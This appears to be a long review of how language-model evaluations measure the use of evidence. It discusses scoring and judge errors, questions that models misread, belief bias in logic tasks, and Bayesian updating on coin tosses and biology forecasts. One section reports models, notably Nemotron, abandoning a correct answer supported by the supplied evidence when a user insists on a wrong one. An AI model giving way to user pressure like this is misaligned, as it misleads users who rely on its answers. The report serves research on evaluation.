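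The ranking of errors also depended on an arbitrary choice. Half of the failures showed signs of more than one type of error, and the program assigned each failure to the first type that matched. Changing the order in which it checked the types moved the share of failures attributed to noticing the evidence and then dropping it from 26.4% to 76.4%, so the order could determine whether this error accounted for most failures.

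These results concern one category of error in school-level mathematics, and both groups of people saw the same example, which may have helped them agree. Still, Beesetty's four recommended checks would suit any study that labels failures: reporting how often labels overlap, changing the order of the tests, having people label a shared sample independently, and tracing one-sided disagreements to the items that produced them, which is how the missing spots were found.

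Judges can also respond to information that has no bearing on quality. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small open models to choose the better of two summaries in 1,000 comparisons. A single language model had written both summaries, with the same content in different words. Without labels, each judge chose the first summary 460 to 550 times. When the researchers labelled the first as the work of a language model and the second as that of an older summarising program, three judges chose the first all 1,000 times, and the other two chose it 750 and 860 times.

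Swapping the labels didn't reverse the judges' choices, as it should have if they simply preferred language models. They still chose the first summary 750 to 1,000 times. Placebo labels, which carried no relevant information, also shifted their choices. The labels disturbed the judgements, but this study doesn't establish why.

The explanations also changed, even when swapping the labels did not change the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations given with and without labels. On their scale, 0.5 means that two texts are unrelated, so figures this high are hard to believe for two comments on the same summaries. A separate measure compared the wording of each explanation with descriptions of the labels. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the label that the cue favoured, compared with 10% or fewer for three of the other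 judges.

Asking for evidence first made the verdicts much steadier. The judge first wrote notes with quotations, which it could not change later, and then scored and ranked the summaries. With this procedure, Gemma-2-9B returned 937 ties without labels and 925 with them. Ties are reasonable for summaries with the same content, but a judge that always returned a tie would be just as steady, so this comparison doesn't show that the procedure recognises real differences. The study also covers only summaries and older models, and gives no margins of error.

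An evidence test should hide the condition from the judge. A judge told that a reply followed a misleading hint may be biased toward finding signs of the hint's influence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* left both the condition and the model's name out of the judge's prompt in its main experiment. Two judges in the paper agreed on 94.4% of a sample of labels, though they only had to identify which answer a reply gave, not why the model gave it.

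### Failures that survive correction

Some failures remain after better scoring. That same experiment gave four open models passages containing the answer, along with a wrong answer the model had given earlier. When a user insisted that the wrong answer was right, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points according to the judge and 30.8 points according to a simple text match. For gpt-oss-120b, the drops were 12.6 and 11.0 points. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain these drops, because the two scoring methods have different weaknesses but gave similar results. The effect was much smaller for Gemma and Qwen3.5, which each lost less than four points by the judge's scores.

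In other runs, Nemotron worked as a search agent and received the decisive passage at the start. In 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer, so a more lenient parser could not have changed those results. The strict parser also rejected some answers because they were in bold type, but accepting them raised the number of correct runs only from 21 to 25.

One of the AusClinBench questions that Epstein repaired is a similar case. Under the supplied clause, a rule applied "unless there are exceptional circumstances", and the options were explicit. Thirteen of the 28 models still chose the option that no exception applied. Neither the wording of their answers nor a missing clause can explain this.

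The scoring view is therefore strongest for particular results, especially sudden collapses and scores near zero. It gives no reason to assume that all the evidence for the other views comes from scoring errors.

### Rescoring without creating a new error

Researchers usually look for scoring errors among disappointing results, which can inflate the corrected score. Suppose a parser marks 60 of 100 replies correct, but four of those 60 are wrong and four of the 40 it marks incorrect are right. The true score is still 60. A researcher who reviews only the 40 failures will find four mistakes and report 64.

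Other choices made after seeing the results carry the same risk. Epstein raised the standard for a satisfactory model from 90% to 95% after early results were known, which made it easier to conclude that models fail. Epstein disclosed the change, and the leading model's result was inconclusive by either standard. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), the researchers had fixed their rules in advance but found two ways to read one of them. The reading they chose raised a headline count from 1 to 5 out of 12. They later decided that this reading was wrong, but by then a related figure of 4 had been public for ten days. They had kept a dated log of their decisions and noted in it whether they had already seen the results, so readers could follow what happened.

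Testers can limit this freedom by writing down the parser, the answer key, the judge's prompt and the main comparison before they collect the replies. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) went further. It tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered the full procedure in March 2026, and then applied it to models that came out later. The procedure could not have been adjusted to suit the later models' results, because those results did not exist when it was registered.

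A scoring rule can contain a bug even if it is fixed in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) preregistered its hypotheses and scoring rules, but a faulty text pattern produced a false gap of 48 percentage points in one set of scores. The researchers found the bug by reading raw replies alongside their scores.

Checking scores by reading the replies is most useful when it is blind. The tester mixes correct and incorrect replies from every condition and hides the score, the model and the condition. A reader writes down the answer each reply gives, and the tester compares these answers with the parser's output. The tester applies any fix to the parser to all the replies, not just the sample, and reports both the old and the new scores. The blinding is imperfect, because a reply may reveal its condition by mentioning the hint or the evidence in the prompt.

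A small sample is enough to catch an error that affects many replies. The citation marker affected about six in ten replies without the hint, so a random sample of ten of them would almost certainly have included an affected one. If an error affects only 1% of replies, a reader would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Readers will also find replies that answer a different question from the one the tester meant, a problem that changing the scoring can't fix.

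## When the model answers a different question

An interpretation failure is a reply that answers a different question from the one the tester meant. The reply may be sensible and the scoring accurate, yet the result looks like a failure to use evidence. Consider an invented prompt:

> In a trial, 200 adults slept with a raw onion by the bed and 200 slept without one. The onion group caught half as many colds. Is it right to conclude that bedside onions prevent colds?

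The model replies, "No, one surprising trial is not enough." This is correct if the tester meant to ask whether onions prevent colds. But if the tester meant to ask whether the trial supports the hypothesis, the answer key has "yes" and the reply counts as ignoring the evidence.

This problem can arise even if the model does the arithmetic perfectly. Suppose it gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.02 at baseline, and the trial has a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds rise from 2/98 to 20/98, a probability of 0.17, so the hypothesis is still probably false even though the trial is good evidence for it.

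### Three pairs of questions

A model can confuse whether a conclusion follows from the text with whether it is true. "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk" is a valid argument with a false conclusion, so a model asked whether the conclusion is "correct" could reasonably answer yes or no.

Testers can also confuse validity with believability. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) gave 14 models 160 short arguments and told them to reply "correct" if the conclusion followed. They scored each reply against two keys, one for validity and one for believability. The models did much worse on the believability key, and the paper concludes that they struggle to judge plausibility. But the prompt asked only about validity. The two keys agree on 82 of the 160 arguments, so a model that judged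 every argument's validity correctly would score 51% on the believability key.

Poddar and colleagues also measure belief bias, by subtracting accuracy where the keys disagree from accuracy where they agree. The bias was under 2 points in the best models and 46.9 in the worst. The high figure is again hard to interpret, because the believability key treats nonsense conclusions such as "some zimons are not glorps" as unbelievable. Given the paper's counts of each type of argument, a program that answered "incorrect" whatever the argument said would show a bias of 52 points.

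A model and a tester can also differ over whether the question is what would follow if the evidence were real or whether to believe the evidence. A model that sees an even chance that someone invented the onion trial should answer about 0.09 rather than 0.17. Instructions can make clear which judgement the tester wants. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a sentence with a false answer to a factual question. The models gave the false answer nearly every time when told to answer only from the document, and in 6–71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. With no instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 99.1% of the time, so by default it seems to have treated the question as one about the document. Calling this gullibility would overlook how much the answers depended on the wording of the instructions.

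Clear instructions do not remove every failure, as MedCounterFact's sceptical prompt showed. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to ignore its own beliefs and answer from a passage. Its accuracy was still about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted those beliefs than when it agreed with them. When told to use only its own knowledge instead, the model scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with its beliefs and 33.7% with one that plausibly contradicted them.

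A prompt can also leave unclear whether the tester wants the hypothesis that the text favours or the one that everything the model knows favours. The onion trial favours prevention, but general knowledge favours no effect. Asking for the probability of prevention with and without the trial reduces this problem, because a rise from 0.02 to 0.17 shows that the model counts the trial as evidence for prevention, even though its final answer is low.

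### How often models misread

*Prospective Interpretation Risk* (Yang, Deen and colleagues, 2026) measured misreading separately from wrong answers. Five open models answered 6,629 factual questions and, in separate requests, picked which of two tasks each question required, such as naming a particular thing or naming its category. In 56.4% of cases, a model identified the task correctly but answered wrongly, while in 1.4% it misidentified the task but still answered correctly.

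Misreading rates ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron, though most of Nemotron's excess came from a tendency to pick the last option on the list. Rewriting the questions, nearly always by adding a line that stated the desired output, cut the average misreading rate from 4.16% to 2.31%. The share of wrong answers fell only from 59.3% to 58.3%, so misreading explains few errors on simple factual questions. It could explain more in evidence tests, where the competing questions are closer in meaning.

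*ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark of defeasible reasoning, gives another reason to be cautious about blaming the prompt for failures. Wrong judgements made up 82.6% of failures, and layout alone accounted for only six answers, or 0.1%. But some of these wrong judgements could still have come from misreading the question.

### When premises contradict what the model knows

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested eleven models on six sets of reasoning problems in which some conclusions agreed with common knowledge and others contradicted it. They created one of the sets, CounterLogic, which has 1,800 problems, half of them valid, built from nine forms of argument and everyday categories such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Across the six sets, accuracy averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it did not, even though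 the models were instructed to reason only from the premises.

The researchers think the models can do the logic but fail to set their beliefs aside, so they tried a two-step prompt called Flag & Reason. They first asked the model whether the conclusion was factually correct, then asked in the same conversation whether it followed from the premises. This halved the gap to 7 points and raised accuracy by 4 points on average. Asking both questions in a single prompt did not improve results.

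An appendix reports a test of whether evidence about a conclusion affects models' judgements of validity. Models wrote one text supporting a conclusion and another opposing it. The researchers then added these texts to the problem and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The texts had no bearing on the correct answer, and the prompt warned that they might be made up. Even so, the supporting text raised accuracy on valid arguments and the opposing text lowered it.

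This movement was an error because the question was about logical form, though it is what a tester hopes to see when asking how likely a hypothesis is. The models may have treated the added text as another premise. That would make sense in defeasible inference, but in strict logic an extra premise cannot make a valid argument invalid.

### Do models fail to set belief aside?

The detailed results of Joishy and colleagues support their diagnosis less well than the averages suggest. The gap averages only about 4 points on CounterLogic, the set they balanced most carefully, but 27 on an older set of syllogisms. For the other four sets, the researchers asked models which conclusions were factual and split the problems into two groups based on the replies. The problems in the two groups may therefore differ in difficulty as well as believability.

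The gap figures also cover only valid arguments, for which the right answer is always "yes". On CounterLogic, the two-step prompt raised accuracy on valid arguments by 5 to 6 points but overall accuracy by only 1. Since half the arguments are invalid, accuracy on those must have fallen by roughly 3 or 4 points. The models answered "yes" more often, but the gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions hardly changed.

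The largest gains came on the older syllogisms, where GPT-4o rose from 86.8% to 99.7%. Every model's overall baseline score on these syllogisms matches the average of its scores on valid arguments, so the researchers seem to have scored only valid ones. In that case, a model that always said "yes" would have scored 100%. Showing that the prompt helps models set belief aside would require invalid arguments with believable conclusions, on which models should say "no" more often when given the prompt.

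CounterLogic's questions were easy to misread, because GPT-4o was told to turn each conclusion into an ordinary question and leave out phrases such as "in this context". But the gap was small on CounterLogic and large on the syllogisms, whose prompt explicitly asked about validity regardless of truth. Misreading is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the larger gap.

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested ten models on both valid and invalid syllogisms and found that belief does affect judgements of validity. The table gives the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-32B, in per cent.

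| Argument | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 |

A general tendency to answer "valid" can't explain this pattern, because plausible conclusions raised accuracy on valid arguments and lowered it on invalid ones. Step-by-step reasoning cut the average effect from 35 points to 10. In the *Flying Pigs* study, the two models trained to reason before answering showed almost no gap on syllogisms, though both had gaps of about 15 points on longer narrative problems. The syllogism prompt asked for "yes" or "no" first and step-by-step reasons second, so the other models may have chosen an answer before working through the argument.

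Bertolazzi and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the model never fully separates validity from truth, rather than reaching a sound logical verdict that belief then overrides. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between arguments it called valid and those it called invalid, and between statements it called true and those it called false. The two differences pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The figure for an unrelated distinction between categories was 0.10 to 0.13. Adding the "true" direction to the model's activity could also change whether it called an argument valid.

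### How users express what they believe

How users phrase a claim also signals what they want done with it. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) expresses 3,458 false statements, such as "London is the capital of France", in 19 ways. The versions vary in grammatical form ("Remember that…", "Suppose…"), source ("According to Wikipedia…"), certainty ("might be", "definitely") and tone (formal, sarcastic, emotional).

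After each statement, the models answered two yes-or-no questions, one about the false answer and one about the true answer. They followed the context if they accepted London and rejected Paris, and followed prior knowledge if they did the reverse. The researchers dropped facts the model did not know without the statement, then calculated:

context-following rate = replies that follow the context ÷ replies that follow either the context or prior knowledge

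Across 18 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, commands, emotional appeals and appeals to authority ranked as significantly more persuasive than chance would predict, and weak claims as significantly less persuasive. Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false statements less often than smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, usually followed the false statements less than their untuned versions did.

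Some of these differences are reasonable. "London might be the capital" gives less reason to change an answer than a statement credited to Wikipedia. An emotional appeal adds no evidence, so its effect looks more like compliance. But a user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" is asking the model to accept the claim temporarily. If the model then answers that London is the capital, it may have done what the user wanted, yet the measure counts this reply as persuasion. By contrast, a model that takes a sarcastic statement literally has misread the user.

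Du and colleagues discarded replies other than "yes" or "no", so "Yes in your example, but really it is Paris" would not count, although it shows how the model read the question. Every statement also contradicts a fact the model knows, so a low rate could reflect either good judgement or a refusal to learn anything from the user.

### Diagnosing a failure in order

A tester can separate these causes by working through five checks:

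1. Read the raw response. The citation-marker error came to light this way.
2. Re-score it, checking the parser, the answer key and any judge.
3. Check that the model understood the evidence. In a fresh conversation, ask what the trial found, without mentioning the hypothesis.
4. Restate the question unambiguously. For the onions: "Assume the trial took place as described. Does its result make it more likely, less likely or neither that bedside onions prevent colds?" Ask separately how likely the hypothesis is, given everything the model knows.
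5. Vary the evidence again, using the clear wording, and see whether the answer changes as it should.

If the answer becomes correct at the fourth check and stays correct at the fifth, the original error was an interpretation failure. If the conclusion is still wrong after all five checks, the error is a reasoning failure. The fifth check needs enough items to distinguish an effect from chance. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) raises this problem about the data and scoring in a recent competition on belief and logic.

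A case from the *Flying Pigs* appendix illustrates the checks. A small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 was given two premises. The first was that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes. The second was that some aircraft are not planes. Asked whether any cars are not vehicles, the model answered no. The premises imply that some cars are not vehicles, because otherwise all aircraft would be planes. When the researchers swapped "cars" and "vehicles", the model answered yes, which was both logically correct and factually true.

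The raw response to the first version is an argument that the statements do not settle the question, and it never mentions that cars are vehicles. It is still marked wrong after re-scoring. A two-label scorer treats "the text does not support this" the same as "no", although it is a weaker claim. The model also understood the evidence, since it repeated both statements accurately and pointed out that the second contradicts the outcome described in the first.

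The fourth check is still missing because the question about cars doesn't tell the reader to accept the premises. A tester should ask, "Assume both statements are true. Does it follow that some cars are not vehicles?" For the fifth check, the swap already shows that the answer depends on the words. Using nonsense words would remove the influence of belief. In a separate test, the statement about aircraft could be removed, and the conclusion should then no longer follow.

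For now, this is probably a reasoning failure. The model stayed within the premises but missed a valid step. Its reasoning was also inconsistent in the swapped version, where the reply first called the same inference a fallacy and then accepted it. Belief may have decided the answers, but the logic was weak in both replies, contrary to the researchers' view that the logic itself is sound.

Restating the question may help the model reason as well as clarify what the tester wants, so passing the fourth check does not prove that the wording caused the original failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, an underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion, and warns that failing one test does not prove the ability absent. Testers therefore have a reason to restate the question, but users will often write the ambiguous version.

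People also disagree about what a reader can infer from a text. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 items from a dataset of contracts, using a strict definition that requires a conclusion to follow without unstated assumptions. They changed 71 labels from "entailed" to "neutral". One contract limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This forbids any use outside the purposes stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which a lawyer might assume but a logician would not. Two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether the text contained enough information to support the conclusion.

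## Whether beliefs move as far as the evidence warrants

As the otter example showed, a model can change its belief in the right direction every time and still reason badly. It is less likely to get the size of the change right by accident. A model that reasons from evidence should change its belief much more for a systematic survey than for a rumour, and hardly at all for irrelevant text. A compliant model changes its belief about as much for the rumour as for the survey, much as Qwen followed a dog's hint about as readily as a friend's.

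To score whether a model changes its belief by the right amount, a tester has to know how strong the evidence is. The formula in the dog-hint study covered a source of known accuracy that spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong options. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more general rule, in which the correct change also depends on how likely the source is to give that answer when another is correct. A source that is right 75% of the time should multiply the odds of its answer by 9 on such a four-option question, but only by 3 on a two-option question, where all its mistakes fall on a single wrong option.

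Most evidence comes without such numbers. Some tests measure only whether confidence rises and falls with the quality of the evidence. Others use problems simple enough to have an exact answer, or compare many updates with results the models were not given.

### Three assumptions about confidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested three assumptions from Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and measures it as a probability:

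- **Confirmation:** evidence confirms a hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis is more probable with the evidence than without it.
- **Disconfirmation:** evidence disconfirms a hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis is less probable with the evidence.
- **Irrelevance:** evidence is irrelevant if and only if the hypothesis is equally probable either way.

They added a fourth, that stronger evidence makes a hypothesis more probable than weaker evidence does.

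The researchers took science, trivia and mathematics questions that came with a helpful passage, and altered or replaced the passage in five ways. The conflicting version replaced every sentence with one that contradicted it. The incomplete version dropped about half the sentences, and the contradictory version kept them all but added sentences that contradicted half of them. The irrelevant version was a passage from another question. The coincidental version gave the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory or, in mathematics, on faulty working. For the fourth assumption, the researchers wrote pairs of passages that gave the same answer but differed in the credibility of the source, the amount of detail, the date of the findings, or whether the answer came from an experiment or a bystander.

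They also measured confidence in three ways. They had the model state a probability with its answer, read the probability it assigned to the words of the answer (its token probability), or sampled several answers and checked how often the answers agreed. The table gives GPT-4o's average confidence on the science questions, and its accuracy when it stated a probability.

| Passage | Stated | Token probability | Agreement between samples | Accuracy |
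|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 0.621 | 0.872 | 73% |
| Original | 0.986 | 0.799 | 0.968 | 92% |
| Incomplete | 0.948 | 0.744 | 0.923 | 82% |
| Contradictory | 0.977 | 0.813 | 0.965 | 91% |
| Coincidental | 0.902 | 0.833 | 0.959 | 88% |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 | 0.565 | 0.852 | 70% |
| Conflicting | 0.875 | 0.653 | 0.871 | 68% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o both passed the confirmation test, as the original passage raised their confidence on all three sets of questions and by all three measures. They failed the irrelevance test, because an unrelated passage usually lowered both their confidence and their accuracy. Passages from a different field lowered them less, so the models seem to have been distracted most by text that was close to the topic.

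Kim and colleagues conclude that disconfirmation failed too, except in GPT-4o's stated confidence. This conclusion is less secure, because their reported p-values match a comparison of only six pairs of averages, from two models on three sets of questions. Conflicting passages lowered stated confidence in five of the six pairs, but GPT-3.5's confidence on mathematics rose from 0.74 to 0.93, which was enough to offset the five decreases.

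A deeper problem is that the measure records the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives, and the answer can change. In the paper's example, a model reads that animal cells use chloroplasts to produce energy, answers "chloroplasts" and reports a confidence of 0.8. If the model trusts the passage, it should drop "mitochondria", and it has, but its high confidence looks like a failure. The exceptional sixth pair fits this explanation, because GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 8% to 2% as its confidence rose. A crossed design avoids the problem by asking about the same hypothesis every time.

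Stronger evidence raised stated confidence and agreement between samples by a statistically significant amount. It did not raise token probability, so whether the fourth assumption held depends on the measure of confidence. All the models in the study are old.

### Sixty-four tosses of a coin

One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest that a coin lands heads half the time, but the next toss should change the estimate much more after two tosses than after forty. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to measure how much evidence a model acts as if it has.

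Li and colleagues gave models the same evidence in different forms. A record lists every toss in order, while a summary gives only the number of heads and tails. A told rate is a report of the probability of heads from a source whose past accuracy the prompt states. The model gave an estimate, read sixteen new tosses, of which four or twelve were heads, and then gave another estimate. How far the estimate moved shows how many tosses the model's earlier belief was worth. Li and colleagues call this number the belief's weight, but it is a count of tosses, not the weight of evidence measured in decibans.

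For a reasoner who starts with no view about the coin, the target is

probability of heads on the next toss = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

Take a record with 32 heads in 64 tosses. The estimate is 33/66, or 0.50. After twelve heads in sixteen new tosses it should be 45/82, or 0.55. Now take a model that treats the 64 tosses as if they were 17. It also starts at 0.50, but it updates as if it had seen 8.5 heads in 17 tosses:

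(8.5 + 12 + 1) ÷ (17 + 16 + 2) = 21.5 ÷ 35 = 0.61

Both estimates rise, so both would pass a test that checks only direction. But the second rises by 0.11 when the evidence warrants 0.05, because the model updates as if it had not read most of the evidence. A model that treats the 64 tosses as 107 makes the opposite error, and its estimate rises only to 0.53.

To recover this number from real answers, the researchers vary the share of heads in the old and new tosses and fit

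new estimate = *c* + *a* × (old share of heads) + *S* × (new share of heads)

The belief is worth the number of new tosses multiplied by *a* ÷ *S*. For the perfect reasoner in the example, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so the belief is worth 16 × 4 = 64 tosses. Because the formula uses the ratio of *a* to *S*, a model that shrinks all its estimates towards 0.5 gets the same score as one that doesn't.

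When nine open models answered without writing out any reasoning, they treated 64 tosses as if they were between 20 and 53 tosses when given a record, and between 9 and 151 when given a summary. Even when a model gave nearly the same estimate for both forms, new evidence could move the two estimates by different amounts. Li and colleagues paired records and summaries whose estimates agreed within 0.02 and added the same sixteen tosses to each. In four of six models, the summary's estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the record's. In Qwen3.8-27B, the record's estimate moved 2.5 times as far as the summary's, and only Qwen3-32B moved both by the same amount.

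Even the layout of the tosses affected how much Llama 3.1 8B's predictions moved. When the new tosses started a fresh line, its prediction of the next toss had a slope of 0.36 against the new tosses, nearly twice the correct 0.20. When the same tosses continued the old line, the slope was 0.00.

Reasoning removed most of these differences. When three Qwen models answered directly, a record of 64 tosses was worth 17 to 30 tosses, and a summary was worth 16, 23 or 107. When they reasoned first, both records and summaries were worth 58 to 67. This is because each model, after the new tosses, added the old and new counts and computed one proportion from the total in 94–99% of its reasoning traces. The answer then depended on the count the model had written, even when that count was wrong. In one trace, Qwen3-32B counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41%, while the true count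 gives 42%.

Some commercial models came close to the target without extended reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off for nearly all its replies, treated the record and the summary as each worth 58 to 64 tosses. GPT-6 Sol treated the record as worth 67 to 72 tosses but the summary as worth 39 to 49. Claude Opus 5.5 treated both as worth 66, though its reasoning could not be switched off. Outsiders can't tell what any of these models computes before it replies.

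The researchers' explanation is that the open models make a new estimate from the text still available to them each time they answer, rather than keeping a tally of the evidence. In one check on Llama 3.1 8B, hiding the first 48 tosses of a record from the later text left 34% of the record's influence on the current prediction and 29% of its worth measured in tosses. This result fits the explanation but doesn't rule out a tally stored somewhere else.

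A rate reported by a source is harder to update, because it comes with no count to which new observations can be added. A good reasoner relies on the report until the observations contradict it, then drops it. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time says that a coin lands heads with probability 0.25, and twelve of the next sixteen tosses are heads. If the source is uninformative whenever it is wrong, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it is right falls from 95% to about 1%, and the estimated probability of heads should rise to about 0.72. If only four tosses are heads, the estimate should stay at 0.25.

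Only one of the six models, Qwen3-32B, both discounted an unreliable source at the start and dropped the source's claim after contrary tosses. The wording of the question also had a large effect. Llama 3.1 8B did not revise the rate it had been told when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. When asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, which should give the same answer, it gave that rate as much weight as 54 tosses.

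Even with reasoning, the models treated the source differently. In their traces, Qwen3.8-27B most often ignored the source and used only the tosses, while Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right. This limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the success with records and summaries. Most evidence outside games of chance is more like a report than a tally, so a model that can add counts may still misjudge a clinical trial.

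### Forecasting experiments in biology

In the biology test by Igoe and colleagues, each hypothesis comes from a real measurement that the researchers withheld. No single update has an exact target, so the researchers check whether the models' updates match how often the withheld measurements supported the hypotheses.

They also controlled how relevant the evidence was. For the drug experiments, bioinformaticians ranked results from the same drug in another cell line as most relevant, followed by results from drugs that work by the same mechanism, results from other drugs in the same cells, and a summary of the drug's effects across the whole genome. Unrelated results, which serve as controls, make up a little over a third of the evidence. A third of the evidence pools contain at least four conclusive related results and another third contain none, so a good forecaster should sometimes stay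 unsure.

The size of the models' updates followed the experts' ranking only loosely. In the drug experiments, the correlation was 0.07 for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B without reasoning, and 0.22 after the researchers trained it on this kind of task. Claude Opus 5 gave the whole-genome summary more weight than the experts thought it deserved. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the experts could be wrong about some of this.

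The test of absolute size compared updates that started from similar probabilities. Suppose a model's updates average 10 decibans in one group and almost zero in another. If the larger updates were warranted, the odds that the hypothesis was supported should be ten times as high in the first group. The slope β is the change in the log of these odds, in decibans, for each deciban of update. A slope of 1 means that the updates were the right size, and a lower slope means that they were too large.

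Every model had a slope below 1. Untrained Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large in decibans. The best trained version had a slope of 0.89, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between the two. Random variation makes the problem look worse than it is, because the researchers sampled each probability only once and a model's answers vary from run to run. But variation can't be the whole cause in at least one case, because a trained version that always gives the same output for the same input still had a slope of 0.41.

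A related test measured whether updates add up. The combined effect of a supporting result and a contrary one should equal the sum of their separate effects. In untrained Qwen3 without reasoning, the combined effect differed from the sum by 7.5 decibans, a factor of more than five in the odds. Training reduced the gap to less than 1 deciban in the versions that state a probability in text.

These models were better at ranking hypotheses than at putting numbers on them. Given one supported and one unsupported hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 gave the supported one the higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. The researchers scored the probabilities themselves with the Brier score:

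Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 for a supported hypothesis and 0 for an unsupported one, so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Claude scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.288, both worse than that, although Claude beat 0.25 on genetic associations. The three trained versions of Qwen3 scored between 0.177 and 0.207.

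The frontier models' probabilities were generally too low, perhaps partly because of the test's design. Half of the hypotheses are true, but only about 9% of the drug measurements in the source data are significant. If a model's starting probability reflects how rarely a given drug affects a given gene, it will be reasonable for laboratory work but too low for this benchmark. Telling models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration somewhat but made their rankings worse. This problem affects the slope β less, because β compares updates that began from similar probabilities.

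### Choosing the next experiment

Judging well how far a result would move a belief should also help one choose which experiment to run. The usual measure of an experiment's value is expected information gain, the average amount of uncertainty that its result would remove. In the otter example, a belief of 0.30 has 0.88 bits of uncertainty, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The May survey could raise the belief to 0.72 or lower it to 0.07. When each finding is weighted by its probability, the survey's expected information gain is about 0.35 bits. The radio caller's report would remove almost no uncertainty.

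Igoe and colleagues offered models sixteen biology experiments with the results hidden. When they asked a model to pick the most informative one, its first choice removed at most 0.062 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 0.023 for a random choice. They then used one of the trained versions to calculate each experiment's expected gain, with a second model generating the possible results. Choosing by expected gain removed 0.155 bits, about 2.5 times as much as the best direct choice.

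That comparison favors the calculation because the method picked experiments to reduce the trained model's own uncertainty, and that same model measured the information gained from every choice. On a different measure, the probability assigned to the true conclusion as results came in, the method did only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5. When the researchers asked a trained version to pick an experiment directly, it did no better than the untrained models.

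### Do stated probabilities measure belief?

All of these tests need to get a probability from a model, but the probability it states may have little to do with how it otherwise behaves. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found stated confidence less reliable than token probabilities and more prone to overconfidence. Other researchers have found the reverse. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which measure looks better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are the same.

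Evidence can also affect the confidence measures differently. When GPT-4o answered science questions, conflicting passages lowered its stated confidence, raised its token probability and left agreement between its samples unchanged. Kim and colleagues report a much larger difference between measures for Gemini 1.5 Flash on trivia questions, where irrelevant passages cut its stated confidence from 0.91 to 0.45 but left its average token probability at 0.88. Accuracy fell by about 24 points in both tests, but only stated confidence fell with it.

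In the coin experiment, a model's stated estimate and its prediction of the next toss could depend on different evidence. Llama 3.1 8B's next-toss prediction followed a record of 64 tosses with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would mean that it followed the record completely. The slope for its stated estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses was only 0.02. When the model was told a rate, the pattern reversed, with slopes of 0.01 for the prediction and 0.99 for the estimate. Because the two kinds of answer can imply different beliefs about the coin, Li and colleagues calculate each belief's worth from one kind at a time. The difference between the two kinds of answer was smaller in some larger models, and Qwen3.8-27B's stated estimate followed the record with a slope of 0.97.

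Stronger models' stated probabilities appear to be a better guide to their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a model's underlying belief about a case from many of its responses, then tested how well that belief predicted its other responses. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of responses. Stated probabilities were much less predictive in weak models, whose inferred beliefs were also less closely related to their actions.

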